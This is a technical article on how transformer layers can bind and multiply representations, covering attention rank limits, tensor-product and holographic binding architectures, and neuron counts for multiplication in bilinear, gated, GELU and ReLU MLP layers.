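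*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) proves that replacing one full-rank attention head can take a very large number of low-rank heads. The task is to return the candidate vector nearest to a query, with all vectors drawn from a sphere in d dimensions. A single full-rank head can do this for any number of candidates by using the dot product as its score. With heads of rank r, even choosing between two candidates requires about (d/r)^(1/ε) heads for a relative squared error of ε, and exponentially many in the high-accuracy limit. If the heads could add their scores before the softmax, d/r of them would form a full-rank score. But each head applies its own softmax first, so the layer averages many choices, each based on only part of the full score. For short lists of candidates, a second layer reduces the requirement to a polynomial number of heads.

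*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) raised the concern about rank by showing that a head whose dimension is below the number of tokens can't produce every possible attention pattern. Every head in a modern long-context model has a dimension far below the number of tokens, but the model doesn't require every pattern. Amsel and colleagues note that later work showed that a rank proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each token attends to only a few others.

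### Matching tensor products without building them

A network can compare two tensor products without computing either. If a head has two queries q₁ and q₂ and each token has two keys k₁ and k₂, then

(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = Σᵢⱼ (q₁ᵢk₁ᵢ)(q₂ⱼk₂ⱼ) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂),

where ⊗ is the tensor product. With 128 entries in each vector, the left side takes 257 multiplications, while each tensor on the right has 16,384 entries. If k₁ encodes a token's colour and k₂ its shape, the product searches for a conjunction of the two, as softmax does with an additive key. Bilinear attention uses such products as attention weights in place of the softmax.

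The identity covers only keys of the form k₁ ⊗ k₂, which have rank one. A token that describes a red square and a blue circle would need the key red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle, which has rank two, so a product of scores is no better than softmax at separating two objects at one position. Two negative scores also have a positive product, so a token that matches neither feature may look like a match.

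The savings limit the rank of the attention matrix, the N by N table of weights that N tokens give one another. If the weights are plain dot products of 128-dimensional queries and keys, the table has rank at most 128 before the causal mask that hides later tokens. *MHLA* (2026) confirms this limit in trained models with linear attention, where the rank stays at or below the head dimension however long the sequence is. Multiplying two scores raises the limit to 128² = 16,384, but if each of 100,000 tokens should attend to a different one, the table is a permutation matrix of rank 100,000. Softmax avoids this limit because it takes the exponential of each score separately, which can produce a full-rank table from short keys.

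*Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (Opazo, 2026) shows that attention can need a large feature rank with only three tokens. Each token is a string of m bits, and the overlap of two tokens is the number of positions where both have a one. The model has to output, for each token, its smallest overlap with any token in the sequence. If x has overlap 0 with y and overlap 3 with z, the correct outputs for x in the sequences (x, y, y), (x, z, z) and (x, y, z) are 0, 3 and 0. An attention head without softmax returns a weighted average, so in (x, y, z) it has to give y more weight than z, and Opazo proves that it must give y more than twice as much.

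In a chain of such comparisons, each has an overlap three higher than the last and doubles the required ratio. Over the whole set of possible tokens, the ratios become exponentially large, so the table of weights must have exponentially high rank. For m = 168, the head must compute each weight as a dot product of vectors with at least 32,768 entries, or features. A squared score with 128-dimensional keys has at most 16,384 features, which is too few. Softmax solves the three-token task with scores computed from vectors of 168 entries.

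The bound assumes that the model reads its answer from the head's output by a linear function plus a constant, which may depend on the querying token. With a nonlinear readout, a head with a single feature can be enough. Opazo shows this for the case where position identifies the two candidates and a ReLU network chosen for each query reads the head's output. The attention matrix alone therefore does not determine what a whole transformer layer can compare.

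### Architectures with built-in binding

The TP-Transformer of 2019 puts a binding operator inside each attention head. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, let every head compute a role vector from the receiving token, in addition to the usual query, key and value. If v̄ is the weighted average of the values the head retrieves and r is the role vector, the head outputs

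O(v̄ ⊙ r).

Both factors depend on the text, so this head can bind a filler to a role it computes from the current input. An ordinary head outputs Ov̄, where O fixes the role.

The motivation was an ambiguity in stacked attention layers. To represent (a/b)/(c/d), a head might attend from a to b and from c to d. If M is the head's output-value map, the positions then contain a + Mb and c + Md. A later head that attends equally to both receives a transformed copy of a + c + Mb + Md, which is the same as it would receive for (a/d)/(c/b). If each retrieved value is first multiplied by a role vector from a or c, the two sums differ by the difference of the fillers times the difference of the roles, the same form as above. The argument leaves out the MLPs between attention layers, which could separate the two cases in an ordinary transformer.

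Schlag and colleagues trained the TP-Transformer on the Mathematics Dataset, which contains school and university problems in 56 categories, written as character strings. After 700,000 training steps, it correctly answered 80.7% of new problems of familiar difficulty, compared with 77.4% for a standard transformer. On problems beyond the training range, such as those with larger numbers, the scores were almost equal, at 52.5% and 52.0%. Longer training raised the TP-Transformer's scores to 84.2% and 55.4%, but they did not train the standard model for that long. The TP-Transformer also had 11% more weights, so binding may not account for the whole gain.

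Some evidence suggests that the model used its roles as intended. When Schlag and colleagues grouped one head's role vectors into 20 clusters, digits in numerators fell into different clusters from those in denominators. When one fraction was divided by another, these clusters were swapped in the second fraction, consistent with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its inverse.

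They would have preferred the full tensor product, but it took too much computation unless they shortened the vectors so far that the model could no longer do the task. Values and roles had 64 entries each, so a head would have produced 4,096 numbers instead of 64, and the output matrices of a layer's eight heads would have grown from 262,000 weights to 16.8 million. The elementwise product keeps only the 64 diagonal entries of the tensor product, but it is a reasonable substitute because learned matrices produce both of its inputs. Training can therefore choose which 64 combinations of value and role directions to multiply.

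The Hrrformer uses circular convolution, and its aim is speed on long inputs. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, bind each key to its value and add all T pairs into one vector:

β = Σₜ kₜ ⊛ vₜ.

Each query then unbinds β, and a softmax is the cleanup step. Computation and memory grow linearly with input length, whereas standard attention compares every pair of tokens. Alam and colleagues rejected tensor products because their size grows exponentially with the number of successive bindings.

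On the Long Range Arena, a set of benchmarks for long sequences, the Hrrformer outperformed the original transformer on every task. It processed 28 times as many examples per second as the fastest earlier method and used 79% less memory than the earlier method that used the least. It was also the most accurate at detecting malware from raw program files, with inputs of up to 131,072 tokens.

These results don't show that the model can look up individual tokens. If β has 1,000 entries and holds 100,000 random pairs, comparing the unbound vector with the right value gives a signal of one and crosstalk of about 10. Deciding whether a file is malicious requires only one answer for the whole input, so it can tolerate noise that would prevent exact recall. Trained keys and values are also not random, and Alam and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the conditions under which the convolution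 code works and adds more noise.

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) returns to the full tensor product. It represents an object as a sum of role ⊗ filler products, using a few orthogonal roles such as shape, colour and position. Its attention mechanism finds objects that match a structured query, extracts one property from each, and binds that property to a new role. The tensor stays small enough to be practical because the roles are few and known in advance, which is not the case for general text.

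Neither the TP-Transformer nor the Hrrformer has become a standard design for language models. For the Hrrformer, a likely reason is that language models often need exact recall from their context, which softmax attention over separate tokens provides. The reason is less clear for the TP-Transformer. Schlag and colleagues compared it with a transformer whose MLPs used ReLU and multiplied no activations together. Language models have since adopted gated MLPs, which multiply two learned projections of each token's vector. An attention head can copy a filler to the position of its role, and the next MLP can do the multiplication, so a separate binding step inside the head may add little.

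## Can a gated or bilinear MLP layer compute an elementwise binding?

A bilinear layer can compute the elementwise product of a role and a filler exactly with one neuron per entry, and a SwiGLU layer can do so with two neurons per entry. Trained layers multiply features together, but in the cases researchers have worked out, the products mostly detect combinations of features. Binding needs many more products at once and a later step that recovers the filler.

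### One neuron per entry

Suppose that an attention head has copied a filler to the position of its role, and that the two lie in separate subspaces of the stream vector x. A learned matrix A can then extract the role, so that Ax = r, and B can extract the filler, so that Bx = f. The bilinear layer computes

C(Ax ⊙ Bx) = C(r ⊙ f),

and C writes the bound vector to the stream. Vectors of length d take d neurons, and no bilinear layer can manage with fewer. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, prove that a sum of d independent products, such as the dot product r·f, already needs d neurons, and that a narrower layer cannot come arbitrarily close to it. Normalisation before the layer divides x by some number n, so the layer returns r ⊙ f divided by n², which has the same direction.

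A can extract the role exactly whenever the two subspaces share only the zero vector, even if they are not perpendicular. If they are close together, though, the rows of A must be long, which amplifies whatever else is in the stream. To read a role direction that lies 30 degrees from a filler direction, a row must be twice as long as it would be at 90 degrees, and at 6 degrees it must be almost ten times as long.

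Training may settle for an imperfect separation instead. If Ax = r + αf and Bx = f + βr, the product is

(1 + αβ) r ⊙ f + β r ⊙ r + α f ⊙ f.

The two squared terms each depend on only one of the vectors, so they don't help show which vectors were paired. With α = β = 0.1 and normally distributed entries of variance 1, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to a product whose standard deviation is about 1. But if all entries are ±1, every square is 1, so the squared terms add the constant α + β to each entry, which a bias in a later layer can remove.

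Two vectors with ±1 entries can share a subspace completely, because a layer can compute their elementwise product from their sum. The vectors from the earlier example, square = (1, −1, 1, −1) and red = (1, 1, −1, −1), add up to (2, 0, 0, −2). Squaring each entry gives (4, 0, 0, 4), and halving each result and subtracting one gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which is square ⊙ red. This works because an entry of the sum is zero exactly when the signs differ. It doesn't work for real numbers in general. For example, 1 and 3 have the same sum as 2 and 2 but a different product, so no layer that receives only the sum can compute the product.

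### Two gated neurons per entry

Few language models use purely bilinear layers. SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated layer, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that have it. Its activation function is swish(a) = a·s(a), where s is the logistic function, which rises from zero to one. Since s(a) + s(−a) = 1,

swish(a) − swish(−a) = a·s(a) + a·s(−a) = a.

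Multiplying both sides by b gives

swish(a)b − swish(−a)b = ab.

Each term on the left is the output of one SwiGLU neuron. The two neurons have the same row in B, opposite rows in A and opposite columns in C. For a = 2 and b = 3, they contribute 5.285 and 0.715, which add up to 6. The result is exact for inputs of any size, apart from rounding.

The same proof covers GEGLU and ReGLU, which use GELU and ReLU as their activation functions. GELU multiplies a by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than a, and the probabilities for a and −a sum to one. ReLU multiplies a by one if it is positive and by zero otherwise. The proof does not cover the original GLU, because its gate is s(a) alone and the difference s(a) − s(−a) equals tanh(a/2), which is close to a/2 only when a is small.

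To bind vectors of length 1,000, a SwiGLU layer therefore needs 2,000 neurons, or about 12% of a layer with 16,384. If the role's entries are all ±1, half as many will do. Write g for any of the three activation functions. The identity implies that g(a) equals a/2 plus a term that depends only on the size of a, not its sign. For a = ±1 that term is a constant e, so one neuron gives

g(a)b = ½ab + eb,

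with e = 0.5 for ReLU and about 0.23 for swish. The second term is a multiple of the filler. The filler itself is still in the stream, so a later linear map can subtract it.

Arefin and colleagues tested whether training finds the two-neuron solution. They trained small gated layers to output the product of the first two of four random inputs. With two neurons, both ReGLU and SwiGLU fitted the product almost to machine precision. This was an easy test, with 200 examples, several restarts and an optimiser suited to small problems. It also covered only a single product, rather than a thousand in parallel.

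### Circular convolution

Because the Fourier transform is linear, the layer's own matrices can turn an elementwise product into circular convolution: A extracts the role and transforms it, B does the same for the filler, and C applies the inverse transform. For vectors of length two, the convolution is

(r₀f₀ + r₁f₁, r₀f₁ + r₁f₀),

which seems to need four products. But let

s = (r₀ + r₁)(f₀ + f₁)
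t = (r₀ − r₁)(f₀ − f₁).

The convolution is then (½(s + t), ½(s − t)), so two products are enough.

Longer vectors also have complex Fourier coefficients. If d is even, a real vector of length d has two real coefficients and d/2 − 1 independent complex ones, and the rest mirror these. A product of two complex numbers,

(p + iq)(u + iv) = (pu − qv) + i(pv + qu),

takes four real products, which makes 2d − 2 neurons in total. A standard trick reduces the four products to three: compute u(p + q), p(v − u) and q(u + v), then subtract the third from the first for the real part and add the first two for the imaginary part. This lowers the total to 1.5d − 1. For d = 1,000, a bilinear layer needs 1,998 neurons without the trick and 1,499 with it, and a SwiGLU layer needs twice as many.

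Direct convolution would take a million products at that length. The saving depends on A, B and C containing the right transforms. A network that also learns its role and filler codes doesn't need those transforms, because it could learn codes that are already in a convenient basis and multiply them entry by entry.

### Order and inverses

Both factors in a bilinear layer come from the same vector x, so the output along any direction is xᵀQx for some matrix Q. Q is the sum of a symmetric part, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part A, which equals minus its transpose. The antisymmetric part contributes zero, because xᵀAx is a single number and so equals its own transpose, which is −xᵀAx. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) also use the converse, that two bilinear layers compute the same function only if their symmetric parts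 agree.

If role and filler lie in separate subspaces, the symmetry of Q does not limit what the layer can bind. The products of a role entry with a filler entry fill one off-diagonal block of Q, and symmetry only requires the opposite block to mirror it. But swapping a neuron's rows in A and B leaves its output unchanged, so researchers can't tell from a bilinear layer's weights which factor is the role.

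The elementwise product is also commutative, so if a network binds dog to man by multiplying their vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same code. Applying a permutation Π to one factor solves this, since dog ⊙ Π man generally differs from man ⊙ Π dog. The permutation needs no extra neurons because B can include it. But the layer can permute the correct factor only if an earlier component has already put the biter and the bitten in different subspaces.

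Unbinding takes another multiplicative layer, whose factors are the queried role and the stored sum. With ±1 codes, the layer only has to multiply the sum by the role again, but with real-valued codes it has two options, both imperfect.

One option is to divide by the role. A bilinear layer cannot compute a reciprocal, but if the roles come from a fixed list of linearly independent vectors, A can map each role to its inverse. Division amplifies crosstalk wherever an entry of the role is close to zero. About 8% of normally distributed entries with variance one lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so in a code of length 1,000, division multiplies the crosstalk by more than ten in about 80 entries. Alam and colleagues note that the exact inverse for circular convolution has the same form, with one reciprocal for each Fourier coefficient.

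The other option is to multiply by the role a second time, which returns r²f in each entry. If the role's entries are normally distributed, scaling the result by a constant c leaves an expected squared error of 1 − 2c + 3c² times the filler's variance. This error is smallest at c = 1/3, where it is 2/3 of the variance, compared with the 1/2 that Hiratani and Sompolinsky found for convolution. A network that learns its codes can therefore reduce this error by keeping the role's entries nearly equal in magnitude.

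### Learned operators need not match designed ones

Hiratani and Sompolinsky also derived a lower bound on the unbinding error of bilinear operators, whether designed or learned. The bound applies to operators that return the filler at its original strength on average. If a memory of length M stores L pairs of vectors of length N, then under mild conditions the leading term of the error is at least LN/M times the filler's variance.

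When the memory is as long as the vectors, the error therefore grows at least as fast as the number of pairs, whatever the operator. For ten pairs, the error is 9.25 with the octonion operator, about 10 with convolution, 11 with the elementwise product of normally distributed vectors, and 19 with the additive code. All of these exceed the filler's variance, so the network needs either a cleanup memory or a longer vector for the sum. In simulations with a cleanup memory of 5,000 vectors of length 96, a table of random numbers produced about as many wrong answers as convolution. The octonion operator did better with few pairs, but its advantage disappeared as pairs were added and the vectors lengthened in proportion.

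A longer memory lowers the bound. If ten pairs of vectors of length 128 share a memory of 4,096 entries, LN/M is 0.31, and Hiratani and Sompolinsky's formula for a random table gives an error of 0.39. The ratio of the random table's error to the bound grows as the memory approaches the size of the full tensor product, where the error is twice LN/M.

An MLP layer could not hold a random table, because the table's rank is too high. But a bilinear layer with d neurons can compute the elementwise product in any rotated basis. If A and B extract role and filler and then apply arbitrary rotations, the rotated vectors are still normally distributed, and the error stays the same. C can also apply any invertible matrix, provided the unbinding layer reverses it. Training could therefore reach any of an enormous number of equally good solutions, and a researcher who compares a layer only with r ⊙ f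 in one basis could miss them. These results assume vectors with independent normal entries, but the features a language model learns are neither independent nor normal.

### Detecting a combination and binding a pair

A neuron that computes (p·x)(q·x) multiplies two features. If p is the direction for red and q for square, the product is large when both are present, so the neuron detects red squares. One such neuron is not a binding operator, but a hundred could detect every combination of ten colours and ten shapes. Together they would compute a tensor product, with one entry per combination, and a later layer could look up the colour that goes with a given shape. A few detectors for useful combinations would not allow this, because most pairs would activate none of them.

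The difference matters more with larger vocabularies. A thousand roles and a thousand fillers form a million possible pairs. An elementwise product with 1,000 entries uses the same 1,000 products for all of them, including pairs that never occurred in training. To show that a layer binds in this way, researchers would have to show that many products contribute to the representation of each pair and that a later component uses the role to recover the filler.

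Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a method that can help with the first part. They choose a direction in the layer's output, such as the direction that raises the probability of a certain word, and compute the symmetric matrix Q for it. Because Q is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length one with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output in the chosen direction is exactly

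xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

No input data is needed, and a few large eigenvalues mean that a few directions in x account for most of the output.

A single product of two perpendicular unit features gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size, since

(p·x)(q·x) = ¼((p + q)·x)² − ¼((p − q)·x)².

Here the eigenvalues are ½ and −½. An elementwise binding has a very different spectrum. If the chosen output direction is the code for one pair of ±1 vectors, each of the d entries contributes a positive and a negative eigenvalue, and all 2d have the same size. Keeping the top two would preserve only 1/d of the sum of their squares. On known roles and fillers, the output along this direction would still behave much like a detector for the pair, because the codes of other pairs are nearly perpendicular to it. One could tell the two cases apart from the weights even where the outputs look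 alike.

### Products in trained bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the layers' inputs and outputs, and examined one that reverses sentiment. This feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that favour negative words such as "bad". Neither kind interacts much with itself, so both have to be present, as in a logical AND.

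Two eigenvalues of this feature's matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite, so the layer computes something close to a single product. The two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active.

This circuit does slightly more than detect a combination. A second output feature raises the probability of negative words and points in almost exactly the opposite direction to the first, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. Sentiment therefore sets the sign of the output and negation switches it on, as in one entry of an elementwise product. But this is only one entry, from an example that Pearce and colleagues acknowledge they picked by hand, and they did not look for a later layer that recovers the original sentiment.

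They also tested how well a few eigenvectors predict other features, in this model and in two larger ones with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, the prediction from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activity. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. An elementwise binding with hundreds of entries would not normally produce such results, so most of these features probably respond to one or two directions. A single eigenvector contributes only a squared term, which does not require two different features.

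A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation unexplained, and many small products could account for part of it. The results also depend on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times as long, its average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. Autoencoders are trained to find features that are active on few inputs, so a dense bound vector might not appear among them.

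The method gives similar results for images. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a handwritten-digit classifier, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Many of the eigenvectors resembled whole digits or parts of them. However, recognising a digit does not require storing arbitrary pairs, so the network had little need to learn a binding.

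Findings about bilinear layers may carry over to SwiGLU, because the two perform similarly. In the story model, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same amount of data, and nearly equal after the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a pretrained 1.1-billion-parameter model. They replaced a·s(a) with a·s(βa) and gradually lowered β from one to zero, where the gate becomes a/2 and the layer is bilinear. After 400 million tokens of fine-tuning, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its original gates. The layers therefore don't need the gate's nonlinearity for most of what they do, though the fine-tuning may have changed how they do it.

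### Gated neurons in language models

Studies of ordinary gated models are harder to relate to binding because they describe individual neurons. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works that use tensors to interpret language models and calls the area one of the least developed in its survey.

Some gated neurons use their two factors to compute a square. In Llama 2 7B, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found neurons with unusually large output weights whose rows in A and B point in almost the same or opposite directions. The input's component in that direction is negligible for most tokens, but when it is large, the layer amplifies it quadratically and produces the extremely large activations seen on a few tokens. These neurons multiply activations by activations, but they don't bind different things together.

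*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the weights of every MLP neuron in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In most neurons, the gate's row in A and the other factor's row in B were nearly perpendicular, so the neuron multiplies values read from two different directions. Random vectors with this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so the result does not show that training has separated roles from fillers.

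Two perpendicular directions can also represent the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both directions responds positively only when both components are positive, although a swish gate also allows a weak positive response when both are slightly negative. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" and suggest that it makes detection more precise. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when both of its input directions indicate that "well" is likely, such as after "Oh". For their examples, they chose easily interpreted neurons from the last layers, so it is unclear how common double checking is elsewhere.

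Another common type of neuron could in principle take part in binding. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write in a direction similar to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. In over 80% of these neurons, the output resembles the row in B, while the gate reads something different. Such a neuron computes g(a)b and writes it in roughly the direction b was read from. If many of these neurons read a from one role and b from one filler, they would strengthen or weaken each component of the filler by an amount that depends on the role, which would be an elementwise binding written over the filler.

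Gerstner and Schütze suggest instead that these neurons add related concepts, such as Dublin when the input contains Ireland, as an early step in recalling facts. Their measurements fit both accounts. A single neuron's weights look the same whether it works alone or supplies one entry of a bound vector, so researchers can detect the two-neuron construction only by comparing neurons.

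## How many ReLU or GELU neurons does one multiplication need?

A plain MLP layer, Bσ(Ax), never multiplies one activation by another, so it has to compute products using its activation function σ. Four GELU neurons can multiply two small numbers almost exactly. Four ReLU neurons can do so only if the numbers come from a small set, such as 1 and −1. For arbitrary numbers between −1 and 1, a simple construction with one ReLU layer needs 20 neurons to keep the error within 0.01.

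### Four smooth neurons

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, derive a multiplication gate from the Taylor expansion of the activation function around zero:

σ(t) = σ₀ + σ₁t + ½σ₂t² + …,

where σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ are the function's value, slope and second derivative at zero. In the sum σ(t) + σ(−t), the odd terms cancel, which leaves 2σ₀ + σ₂t² plus terms of order t⁴. Taking this sum for t = u + v and subtracting the same sum for t = u − v also removes the constant:

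σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v) ≈ σ₂[(u + v)² − (u − v)²] = 4σ₂uv.

Dividing by 4σ₂ gives uv. The approximation improves as u and v get smaller. A can make them arbitrarily small by multiplying both by a small number λ, and B then divides the result by λ².

For GELU, σ₂ is about 0.80, and the next term in the series lowers the computed product of small u and v by a fraction of about (u² + v²)/3. Without scaling, u = v = 1 gives 0.60 instead of 1, while λ = 0.1 gives 0.993. Lin and colleagues likewise suggest that a factor of about ten is enough for a reasonably good approximation.

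Scaling reduces numerical precision. With λ = 0.1 and u = v = 1, the four activations are 0.116, −0.084, 0 and 0. These mostly cancel, and the product is computed from the remaining 0.032. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, rounding the activations can change the result by up to 0.015, more than the approximation error.

Lin and colleagues prove that a single hidden layer with a generic smooth activation function needs all four neurons. A transformer can sometimes manage with two, because the residual stream also carries u and v past the layer. GELU satisfies σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, the identity behind the exact gated product, and substituting it into the gate gives

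uv ≈ [σ(u + v) − σ(u − v) − v]/(2σ₂).

Two neurons compute the first two terms, and a later linear map can subtract v.

### What ReLU neurons compute instead

The gate fails for ReLU, which is straight on both sides of zero and so has no curvature to exploit. Scaling does not help either, since ReLU(λt) = λReLU(t) for any positive λ. The sum ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) is |t|, so the same four neurons compute

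½(|u + v| − |u − v|) = sign(uv) · min(|u|, |v|).

If u and v have the same sign, |u + v| is the sum of their magnitudes and |u − v| is the difference, so (|u + v| − |u − v|)/2 is the smaller magnitude. If the signs differ, the two terms swap values and the result is negative. For 0.5 and 0.2, this signed minimum is 0.2, whereas the product is 0.1.

When both entries are ±1, the signed minimum equals the product. Two neurons and a bias are then enough, because |u + v| is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ:

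uv = |u + v| − 1.

This recovers square ⊙ red from square + red, as squaring did in the previous section. One neuron is enough if a later map can subtract u + v, since |t| = 2ReLU(t) − t.

Sparse codes may also contain zeros. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, give an exact formula for entries of 0, 1 and −1, which make up most of the matrices that their small networks had to multiply:

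xy = ReLU(|x + y| − 1) − ReLU(|x − y| − 1).

Each term takes two neurons, since ReLU(|t| − 1) = ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(−t − 1). The signed minimum is also exact for these entries and needs no biases. The benefit of the biases in Chughtai and colleagues' formula is that they keep all four neurons off unless both entries are nonzero.

Layer normalisation is a reason to prefer the version without biases. Its divisor can vary from token to token, but a fixed bias of −1 is right only if the divisor stays nearly constant, and so is subtracting u or v from the stream. The signed minimum works at any scale, because dividing both inputs by the divisor also divides the output by it.

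The signed minimum approximates multiplication poorly but binds real-valued codes well. If role and filler have independent, normally distributed entries, its correlation with the product is 0.94. Applying the signed minimum again, to the bound vector and the role, returns each filler entry with its sign intact and its size capped at that of the role entry. With the best scaling, the remaining error is 0.31 times the filler's variance, compared with 0.67 when both binding and unbinding use multiplication. This advantage holds for a single stored pair. With several pairs, the second signed minimum caps the whole sum instead of each pair separately, so it doesn't distribute over the sum as multiplication does, and one application can't unbind every pair in the same way. A network trained with ReLU might therefore bind without approximating a product, and testing only for products would describe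 its operator slightly wrongly.

### Real numbers in one ReLU layer

A ReLU layer can approximate the product of two real numbers u and v by approximating the two squares in uv = ¼[(u + v)² − (u − v)²]. Each ReLU neuron adds one kink to a piecewise linear function, so a group of neurons can approximate a parabola with connected straight segments. A segment of width h that meets the parabola t² at both ends lies above it by at most h²/4, at the midpoint.

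If u and v lie between −1 and 1, their sum and difference lie between −2 and 2. With n neurons in total, each square gets n/2 pieces of width 8/n, so its error is between zero and 16/n². The errors of the two squares partly cancel, and the factor of ¼ reduces what remains. The error of the product is therefore at most

4/n².

Multiplying two numbers with an error of at most 0.01 takes 20 neurons, and reducing the error to 0.001 takes 64. For numbers between −3 and 3, a range that covers nearly all entries of a standard normal vector, an error of 0.01 takes 60 neurons.

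The error of a single ReLU layer with n neurons cannot shrink faster than 1/n². Along the line u = v = s, the product is s², and the layer's output has at most n + 1 straight pieces. At least one piece has length 2/(n + 1) or more, and the best straight-line fit to s² over that length has a maximum error of at least 1/(2(n + 1)²). An error of 0.01 therefore requires at least seven neurons.

### Deeper ReLU networks

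Additional layers reduce the error much faster. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, builds x² for x between 0 and 1 from a "tooth" function g, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth each time. If g_s is the result of s applications, then

x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4ᵐ,

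with an error of at most 1/4ᵐ⁺¹. For x = 0.3, the successive approximations are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.094, and the true value is 0.09. Each new term halves the width of the straight pieces, which divides the greatest error by four.

The number of neurons needed for a product thus grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) describes a version with two neurons per layer for the teeth and a third for the running sum, while *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes one that is at most five neurons wide. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry the running sum. Computing the squares of (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2 then takes eight neurons in the first layer and four in each later one, or 4m + 4 for m steps. An error of one in a million takes nine steps and 40 neurons, compared with 2,000 neurons in a single layer.

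But every step uses another MLP layer, and a transformer has only a few dozen. At an accuracy of about 1%, depth saves few neurons: three steps take 16 neurons and give an error of at most 0.004, while one layer reaches 0.01 with 20. The result also isn't available until three layers later, which delays any computation that depends on it. Normalisation between the layers is also a problem, because g has to bend at exactly ½. Yarotsky also proves that with a fixed number k of hidden layers, the error can't fall faster than 1/n²ᵏ as the number of neurons n grows, so keeping the number of neurons logarithmic requires depth to grow with accuracy.

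### The budget for a vector of length 1,000

Elementwise binding of two vectors of length 1,000 needs 1,000 multiplications. The table compares the methods for computing them, including the gated layers from the previous section.

| Method | Values of the entries | Neurons | MLP layers | Largest error per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layer | Any | 1,000 | 1 | None |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU or ReGLU | Any | 2,000 | 1 | None |
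| GELU gate with λ = 0.1 | −1 to 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.007 |
| ReLU, \|u + v\| − 1 | 1 and −1 | 2,000 | 1 | None |
| ReLU, signed minimum | 0, 1 and −1 | 4,000 | 1 | None |
| ReLU, squares from straight pieces | −1 to 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| ReLU, squares from teeth | −1 to 1 | 16,000 | 3 | 0.004 |

If the residual stream can supply the linear terms, the GELU gate needs 2,000 neurons and the ReLU formula for ±1 entries needs 1,000. A model of width 4,096 typically has 16,384 neurons in each plain MLP layer. That is enough for every method here except the single-layer ReLU method that multiplies real numbers accurately, and a GELU layer could perform the binding with a quarter of its neurons. A lack of gates would therefore not by itself prevent a transformer from binding.

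### Products of several factors

Nested binding multiplies a filler by more than one role. To compute a product of n factors in one layer, Lin and colleagues extend their gate to use one neuron for each of the 2ⁿ ways to assign plus or minus signs to the factors. Each neuron receives the sum of the signed factors, and its output weight is the product of the signs. Any term in the Taylor series that omits a factor appears equally often with a plus and a minus, so it cancels. The lowest-order term left is the product of all n factors. They prove that no single layer of this kind can compute this product with fewer than 2ⁿ neurons.

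Binding a filler to two roles in a single layer thus takes eight neurons per entry. Binding it to four roles takes 32 per entry, or 32,000 for vectors of length 1,000. GELU also needs a bias to compute a product of three factors, because its Taylor series around zero has no cubic term.

Multiplying numbers in pairs over successive layers takes far fewer neurons than multiplying them all in one layer. Multiplying a filler by four roles takes four gates, or 16 neurons per entry, arranged in a tree three layers deep. For 32 factors, the tree has 31 gates with 124 neurons in five layers, while a single layer would need more than four billion neurons. A transformer that builds nested structures from real-valued products would probably add one level of nesting per layer.

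Codes with entries of ±1 again need far fewer neurons. The sum of n signs has only n + 1 possible values, and the product of the signs alternates between 1 and −1 from each value to the next. A zigzag line through those points has n straight pieces, so n ReLU neurons and a bias compute the product exactly.

### Other smooth functions

Gated layers also have an advantage on functions that they can't compute exactly. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) compares a plain ReLU layer, which is piecewise linear, with a ReLU-gated GLU, which is piecewise quadratic. For a smooth function of one variable, the theory predicts an error proportional to 1/P² for the plain layer and 1/P³ for the GLU, where P is the number of parameters (slopes of −2 and −3 on a log-log plot).

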